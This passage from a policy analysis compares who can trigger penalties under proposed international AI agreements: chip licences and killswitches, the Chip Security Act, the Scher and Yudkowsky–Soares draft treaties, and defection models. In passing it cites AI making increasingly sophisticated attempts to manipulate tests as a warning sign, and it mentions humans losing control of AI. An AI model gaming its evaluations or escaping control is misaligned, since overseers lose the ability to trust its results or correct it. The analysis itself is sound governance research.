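Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the chips for its own political ends. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with little concern. The most dangerous abuser is a state that has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign any change and keep its rivals under rules that no longer bind it.

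Under a k-of-n rule, a large enough bloc could slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, or force a leading country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to demand enough votes to block a change alone. Blocking takes at least n − k + 1 votes (they say n − k, which is one too few), so a state would need four votes to block a change that requires seven out of ten.

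If the United States and China each get four of the ten votes, nothing can pass without both, and their combined eight votes can pass anything without the rest. The supermajority rule then in effect requires only their two signatures. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept a real supermajority if they were unsure which of them would end up in the minority, but the United States and China already have a good idea which states would.

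Expiry dates are meant to keep everyone running the current rules. Without them, a state could delay an update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rule. But anyone who must sign the renewal can demand concessions before the deadline. A state that had escaped the rules could withhold its signature and let everyone else's chips lock.

Expiry is also a slow punishment. If the parties discover a violation at a random point in a three-month cycle, the chips stop about six weeks later on average, long after a large site could have finished a forbidden run. A one-week lifetime would cut the average wait to three or four days, but it would also give every approver 52 chances a year, instead of four, to withhold approval to extract concessions.

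One answer to hostage-taking is to let some of the approvers extend the old software when they can't all agree on a replacement. If a single signature is enough, an approver could publicly sign a stricter rule while secretly extending the looser one for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer rule existed. Chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim to have lost some chips in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarded processor that numbers every signature, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions unnoticed, but they leave the details to further research.

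Requiring more signatures for an extension prevents this trick but brings back the hostage problem. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can refuse the extension and make demands of the third. If the only approvers are the United States and China, the rule must require either one signature, which lets each country keep the old rules in force for itself, or both, which lets each shut down every chip.

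The last option guarantees some computing whatever happens to the signatures. When its software expired, a chip would fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that let small clusters do anything and perhaps let larger ones run models the approvers had already declared safe. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using AI during a dispute, so a false penalty would do much less harm. States might also accept a k-of-n rule more readily. But a violator could do forbidden work within the allowance, especially as training methods improve. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions could include such a guarantee, and they expect major states to object anyway if a dispute could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

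That guarantee would make it easier to treat research and everyday use differently. Aarne and Petrie describe putting research chips under a veto while leaving the chips that run finished models under the basic rules. This is the most attractive of their variations for a trigger, because the penalty would fall on the activity the agreement restricts and mostly spare other users.

### Whether two rivals would keep the agreement

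Aarne and Petrie test the stability of such agreements with a model of two rival blocs. Each can comply or secretly break the rules to get ahead. Once the other bloc notices, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The payoffs are:

- 1 for each bloc if both comply
- W for a bloc that wins the race
- 0 for a bloc that loses, and 0 for both if the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a major war or humans losing control of AI

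If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, a bloc does better by complying when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times the status quo and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. Defecting is then worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%, which they round to 75%. They think fast detection would keep the chance well below that, so even a perceived risk of catastrophe of about one in ten could be enough to deter defection.

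The 10% is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure because a race without any coordination should be riskier, and because their figure also covers lesser catastrophes. The value of winning is more of a guess. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, which would put it between 2 and 10, and a state with little interest in gaining more.

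The result depends heavily on that guess. If winning is worth twice the status quo, defecting becomes the better choice at a 56% chance of winning. If it is worth five times as much, a bloc with even odds prefers to comply only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 60%. A country that is already ahead is also harder to satisfy. If it has an 80% chance of winning and winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo, it will join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or more, although the other side could offer concessions to attract it.

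In the model, defecting is never worthwhile above a certain level of risk, however likely the defector is to win. The paper gives this threshold as 1/W, but its formula implies 1 − 1/W, which is 33% when W is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie call the conclusion unrealistic because a state certain of winning could slow down and make its own project safer.

The paper acknowledges other simplifications too. The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, though most governments would rather lose to other humans than to a machine. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, defecting would become worthwhile at a 68% chance of winning. The model also assumes that any detected breach, however small, ends the agreement. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection or run a minor experiment, and the agreement's survival could depend on how the others responded.

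The most important omission for choosing a trigger is false alarms. Suppose an agreement between two honest blocs has a 20% chance of collapsing into an even race because of a mistaken accusation. Complying is then worth about 0.94 instead of 1, and a bloc does better by defecting once its chance of winning exceeds 69%, down from 74%, so false penalties weaken deterrence here too.

### Why chips that only report may be safer

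Aarne and Petrie think an agreement may be more stable with chips that only report violations than with chips that block them. If the chips only verify compliance, both sides keep hardware that can do anything. When one side cheats, the other can respond at once, so the cheater gains little and its chance of winning stays near 50%. In the model, defecting is then worth about 0.68.

If the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them gets a head start, because its rival's chips are still locked. If that raises its chance of winning to 80%, defecting is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. A software flaw would be especially dangerous, because one discovery could unlock a very large number of chips at once.

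Aarne and Petrie point out a weakness in the argument. Under a verification-only agreement, both sides have large stocks of unrestricted chips, and a breakdown could turn into a reckless race within days. Enforced rules would slow that down. Enforced rules would also be better if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025.

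Their reasoning suggests that the penalty should not fall on the victims. If a violation is confirmed, only the violator's chips should stay locked, and the other parties need a quick way to release their own. If every approver had to sign, the violator could block that release.

### Switches that either side can use

Scher and colleagues describe more drastic options in their notes on withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's large clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's. Alternatively, every new chip could need continuing approval from several parties, who would stop approving it if its owner's country left the agreement. Their draft requires neither, but it lists remote deactivation by its council as a possible tool when nobody can verify compliance. Because the council decides by consensus, an accused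 member could block the deactivation.

A killswitch is the clearest example of a trigger controlled by a single party. It could stop a forbidden run before inspectors arrived, but if the accusation were mistaken, the damage would be permanent. A licence that lapses does less harm because the parties can renew it the next day. International law prefers countermeasures that a state can reverse, which is another reason to choose licences over killswitches.

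Two states with killswitches might deter each other, but only if each could still use its switch after losing its own clusters. Otherwise, each side would have a reason to act first in a crisis. The parties could reduce that danger by keeping the switches independent of the chips that can be shut down.

States could also use a shut-off power for bargaining. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto over computing that would give a lagging country leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a "less explosive" version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal that states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This might help keep the peace, but it would no longer be a penalty for breaking a rule, because a country that fell behind could threaten to switch off the chips of a rival that had complied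 with everything.

### Back doors and the Chip Security Act

Governments could object that a foreign power might control the chips in their banks, laboratories and armed forces. China has already raised this objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited claims that Nvidia's technology could track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its products contained back doors. Its chief security officer then argued that kill switches would help hackers, because anyone who found a weakness built into the hardware could exploit it.

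Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, but it is sound. A shut-off signal that works for an international council would also work for anyone who stole the council's keys. Aarne and Petrie also take the fear of back doors seriously, citing the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened encryption standards. They propose an open design in which engineers from rival countries justify every choice to one another.

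If the countries can't cooperate even that far, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit a forbidden run, but either could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong answer, which would lock them.

The United States is moving towards its own chip controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop chip smuggling to China. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent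 was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is now likely to become law.

The act would require companies to track exported chips, but not to build in an off switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible tracking methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it announced on 30 November that AI cloud companies outside the United States would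 have to use its tracking software.

The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the bill and says location checks would protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That may be true of a signal that reveals only roughly where a chip is. But it will not reassure Beijing much, because the bill also requires the Commerce Department to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, and China would have no say in which ones the department chose.

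The American approach would give chipmakers and officials practical experience with tracking, which an international agreement would need. But it could also make a shared system harder to negotiate, because it would put the first widely used controls under a single government. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an international key would be the only one.

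## Who holds the trigger in drafted AI agreements

By early December 2026, governments and AI companies had made several promises about AI, but none carried a preset penalty.

Executives whom President Trump gathered in September signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor may find that a company broke its commitments, but a voluntary agreement doesn't require anyone to act on the finding. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks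 teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

In separate talks in September, those two countries agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A trigger needs a written rule that a state can break, and the talks have produced none. The incident channel is more useful for now because it gives an accuser somewhere to raise a concern.

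At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He added that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These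 would help to establish facts, but negotiators would still have to agree on a penalty and on who could trigger it.

Participants in Barbados also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Such pools would complicate a chip cut-off, because penalising the host country would also affect the neighbours that share its chips.

### Two members who must agree

Researchers have gone much further than governments in drafting AI agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in July 2026, has 15 articles with notes on each. Its Executive Council starts with the United States and China and can act only when both agree. The council can admit other members, each of which would also have a veto.

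Any party can raise a concern about another. The accused party then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council to settle the matter. A council that finds a violation can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

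None of these penalties is automatic. The council must agree that a violation occurred and then agree on the response, and the draft sets no deadline for either decision. It also doesn't bar the accused country from voting, so China or the United States could block a finding that it had broken the limit.

China could also block the investigation. Any party can request a challenge inspection without waiting for the five days to pass, but the council must approve it by consensus, so a single member can stop it. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but dropped its reverse vote. Once the council approves an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

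The agreement's technical body can act faster. It can order a pause in a model's training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour in the model. Each council member can veto its decisions, so China could cancel a pause on a Chinese run, but the pause would stand until it did. This helps if a government would be embarrassed to use its veto.

The technical body's Director-General makes the 30-day emergency changes to training limits described earlier, and can make the same kind of change to the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. It is unclear whether a council member could veto a change within the 30 days. The emergency power also depends on having a Director-General, whom the council must appoint by consensus every four years. Either country could block an appointment and leave the post empty, as the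 United States did with the WTO's appeal court. The two countries also pay the whole regular budget while they are the only members.

Either country can use one strong power alone without resorting to force, which is to refuse training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues include this rule to control training, but a state could use it as a penalty. If China blocked a finding against itself, American inspectors could refuse every declared Chinese run in that range. They would need no accusation or vote, but the refusals would punish lawful research and leave any secret site running. China could respond by refusing American runs.

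### Force on one state's judgement

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The acting state needs credible evidence that someone is doing forbidden work or is about to, whether or not the target is a party to the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

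The acting state must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies its targets and commits to stopping under stated conditions. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, once the target verifiably gives up its chips or other key equipment, or once the acting state decides that the threat is over.

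The draft requires less evidence than it appears to, because its presumption about intent treats evidence of a training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP as evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence. A company's secret run could expose its host country to attack if the attacker could argue that force was necessary and proportionate.

The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds the action unjustified, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. But that finding also needs consensus, so the United States could block a finding against its own strike, while a small state that bombed a neighbour's data centre could not.

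The draft therefore requires consensus for the milder collective penalties but lets one state start the harshest measure on its own judgement. Suppose American intelligence suspects a secret Chinese run. An inspection could show whether the suspicion is correct, but China can block the inspection, any finding and any joint sanctions. The United States would then have to choose between unilateral measures based on its own intelligence. In the earlier monitoring example, inspections raised the share of cases that were real from 3% to 71%. The consensus rule can remove that check when two nuclear powers are in dispute.

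We can roughly estimate how much this encourages a state to act alone. Let P be the accuser's confidence that the charge is true, D the damage if the forbidden run finishes, S the cost of a strike (including retaliation), and q the chance that the council would stop a real violation in time. If a strike would certainly stop the run, it costs less than relying on the council when

P × (1 − q) × D > S.

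Suppose a strike is 40% as bad for the accuser as a finished run. If the council would stop half of real violations, the accuser must be more than 80% sure of a violation before a strike makes sense. If the accused can block the council, the council would stop no violations, and the accuser needs to be only 40% sure. These figures are illustrative, and a strike on a nuclear power could be worse than the run it prevented, in which case the accuser would hold back and the violation would go unanswered.

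An accuser's fears may also be wrong. Patell and Guest warn that rivals who see American AI development as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the shift in power they fear is not technically possible. Article XII would give these rivals a legal text to cite.

Its own legal basis is doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act against an expected attack, and training a model is not an attack in the ordinary sense. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, and a state outside the agreement has not consented to its terms.

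### The defence of Protective Actions

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They prefer to spell this out, though other treaties leave it implicit, because they consider the threat of force central to deterrence and because a written rule can limit how states use it. They also hope short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the council before they act.

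States can strike without such a clause, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If strikes will happen anyway, public statements and conditions for stopping could limit the damage. States seem less likely to wait, because deadlines for the accused do not help if the council can remain deadlocked indefinitely.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite also show that force can interrupt inspections. Besides the 2025 strikes, they cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq over its obstruction of weapons inspectors. After the bombing of Iraq, inspectors did not return for almost four years, and Iran has kept them out of its bombed sites since 2025. An attack on a data centre could likewise end the monitoring that the agreement depends on. All three precedents involved powerful states attacking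 much weaker ones, so they are weak evidence about a strike on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues accept that their precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures will work.

They also argue from incentives. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its builder too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat and might agree to a finding against a rogue project on its own territory, which would make the consensus rule much less of a problem. But such a government would also need little deterring. The notes to Article XII justify force partly by the need to deter actors who wrongly think a superintelligence would benefit them. An actor like that on the council could block every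 collective penalty.

### Fifteen members without a veto

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. The treaty text published with it, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares much of its wording with the draft by Scher and colleagues but lets a different set of states block penalties.

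Its council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and the treaty's parties elect the other ten for two-year terms. A majority of the council can approve a challenge inspection or find a violation. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two thirds.

If all 15 members vote, eight can find against China. The earlier voting model assumes that unaligned parties judge a real violation correctly 90% of the time. Under that model, China with two protecting allies would face a finding about 99.6% of the time. If one in five of the convinced members would not vote against a trading partner, the figure falls to about 77%. China would need seven allies to be sure of blocking a finding. These numbers are much higher than under the six-of-nine rule, mainly because the required share is lower and China has a smaller share of the votes.

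The draft doesn't bar the accused from voting. It also doesn't specify whether the "majority" needed for a finding is a majority of the whole council or of those present. Ten members make a quorum, so if it means those present, six votes could be enough to find a violation and call for sanctions against a great power. The parties should settle this before they sign.

The treaty also gives its agency a power close to an automatic trigger. If the agency concludes that its methods can't show that AI hardware isn't being used for forbidden work, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that it stays off. Nobody has to prove a violation, so poor evidence counts against the owner, as it does against the accused in a reverse vote. The agency must also halt AI chip production at plants it can't monitor. An honest company would lose money whenever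 the verification tools fell behind its chips, but it could restart when the tools caught up.

Protective Actions are almost the same in both versions, except that the 15-member council also reports its reviews to a conference of all parties. A majority could condemn a strike by the United States, which the two-member council could not do.

Scher and colleagues defend their smaller council as realistic. They think any workable agreement needs both the United States and China, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must consent to changes. Under their draft, the two council members can amend the whole text by themselves. Under the treaty published with the book, one party's objection can stop an amendment. Their argument fits the record of other treaties, in which powerful states rarely accept a penalty they can't block. A great power is less likely to join an agreement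 with a 15-member council, though such a council is more likely to punish one that does join.

### Institutes, certificates and warning signs

Other proposals would rely on bodies that already monitor AI or trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers of models above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

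This would put the trigger in the hands of technical experts, who would have to rely on tests that cannot settle the question. The review reports that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's score. The UK's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. The review also describes the work of Luca Righetti, who points out that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test for that dangerous ability, but is not necessarily dangerous if it passes. He suggests tests that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

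An ambiguous test would then let a developer continue if the institutes must prove danger, but stop the developer if developers must prove safety, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose. This is the same choice as between an affirmative and a reverse vote, and it would matter more than the number of institutes in the network.

The network would also need rules for disagreements between institutes, which report to governments. When Scholefield and colleagues listed existing institutes in early 2025, China was not on the list. If each institute could pause development only in its own country, the accused's government would in effect hold a veto. If a majority could pause development anywhere, the great powers would have the same objections as to a 15-member council.

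*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes penalising countries by withdrawing their access to markets. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether each country enforces minimum safety standards. Other countries would ban goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them AI chips. The model is partly based on the FATF, whose lists already lead banks to avoid certain countries.

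The scheme's most useful feature is that it spreads enforcement across countries. A country could be required to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Sanctions normally fail because governments don't act together, but here they would have to act together to spare a violator. Russia and China can ignore the restored UN sanctions on Iran with few consequences. If they ignored these bans, they would risk their own access to AI markets and chips.

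The scheme covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder, so a secret project run by an army or intelligence service would fall outside it. The penalty would also be hard to use against the countries that supply most of the world's AI. If the United States lost its certificate, every certified country would have to stop importing goods made with American AI. Many governments would abandon the scheme rather than do that.

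Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, comes closest to proposing a tripwire. Wagman, who formerly chaired the FATF's risk group and led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would make them slow or pause specified work before a model became dangerous. Her examples include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing use. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

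A pause triggered by warning signs would not imply that anyone had broken a rule, so a government could accept one without admitting guilt. But only one of these signs, the use of computing, can readily be metered. People would have to interpret the others and decide whether danger was growing faster than safeguards, which is Wagman's test. Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of the evidence, but as she points out, that doesn't show one government what is happening inside the other's laboratories.

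### Who holds each power

"Silent" means that the draft's articles on council penalties contain no rule. A dash marks a question that negotiators would have to settle, because Scholefield et al. and Wagman offer outlines rather than treaty articles.

| Proposal | Who can accuse | Who decides the facts | Who can block the penalty | Who can end the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, council penalties | Any party | The United States and China together | Either of them | Silent |
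| Scher and colleagues, Protective Actions | The acting state | The acting state | Nobody beforehand | The acting state, the coalition, or the target by giving up its chips |
| If Anyone Builds It, council penalties | Any party | A majority of the council | Eight of 15 members, if all vote | Silent |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Auditors | Network of safety institutes | — | — |
| Trager and colleagues | The certifying body | The certifying body | Participating states acting together | The certifying body |
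| Wagman | Agreed warning signs | — | — | — |

Neither council draft includes a procedure for ending a penalty. Under the two-member council, ending one would presumably take another consensus, so the accuser could keep sanctions in place, as any permanent member of the Security Council can with sanctions on Iran.

### The same violation in China and in a small state

Suppose a site in China with 10,000 H100-equivalents starts a secret run, and American intelligence notices on the first day. The results would be similar if the roles were reversed.

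Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States notifies China. At full speed the run passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 28 hours, before China has to acknowledge the notice. China then denies everything and refuses an inspection. The United States can withhold approval from declared Chinese runs, impose its own sanctions or attack the site. The 15-member council could order an inspection over China's objection and later call for sanctions, but inspectors would probably arrive after the run had passed the limit. China could also keep them out, and other governments would have to decide whether to apply the council's sanctions.

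The safety institutes could pause a run that a developer had declared, but they would not know about this one. The certifying body could act only if the project were civilian, and its members would then face the cost of cutting off a major trading partner. A sudden rise in computing use is one of Wagman's warning signs, but the operators of a hidden site would not report it. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate the rise, and China would dispute their estimate.

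Suppose the same site is in a small state without a seat on either council. The United States and China can order an inspection within hours, because that state has no vote. They can then demand its chips and call for sanctions that few of its trading partners could ignore. Losing its certificate would hurt the small state badly, but other countries would hardly notice the lost trade. But if the state has a patron on the two-member council, the patron can block everything, as Russia did for Syria at the Security Council.

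An innocent small state is in the most danger under the two-member council. If both great powers believe a mistaken report, or both find it convenient to accept one, nobody else can stop the penalty. They could also decide to strike such a state on weak evidence because they expect few consequences. Under the 15-member council, an accuser would need to persuade a majority before sanctions began, but Article XII would still let any single party use force first and explain itself afterwards.
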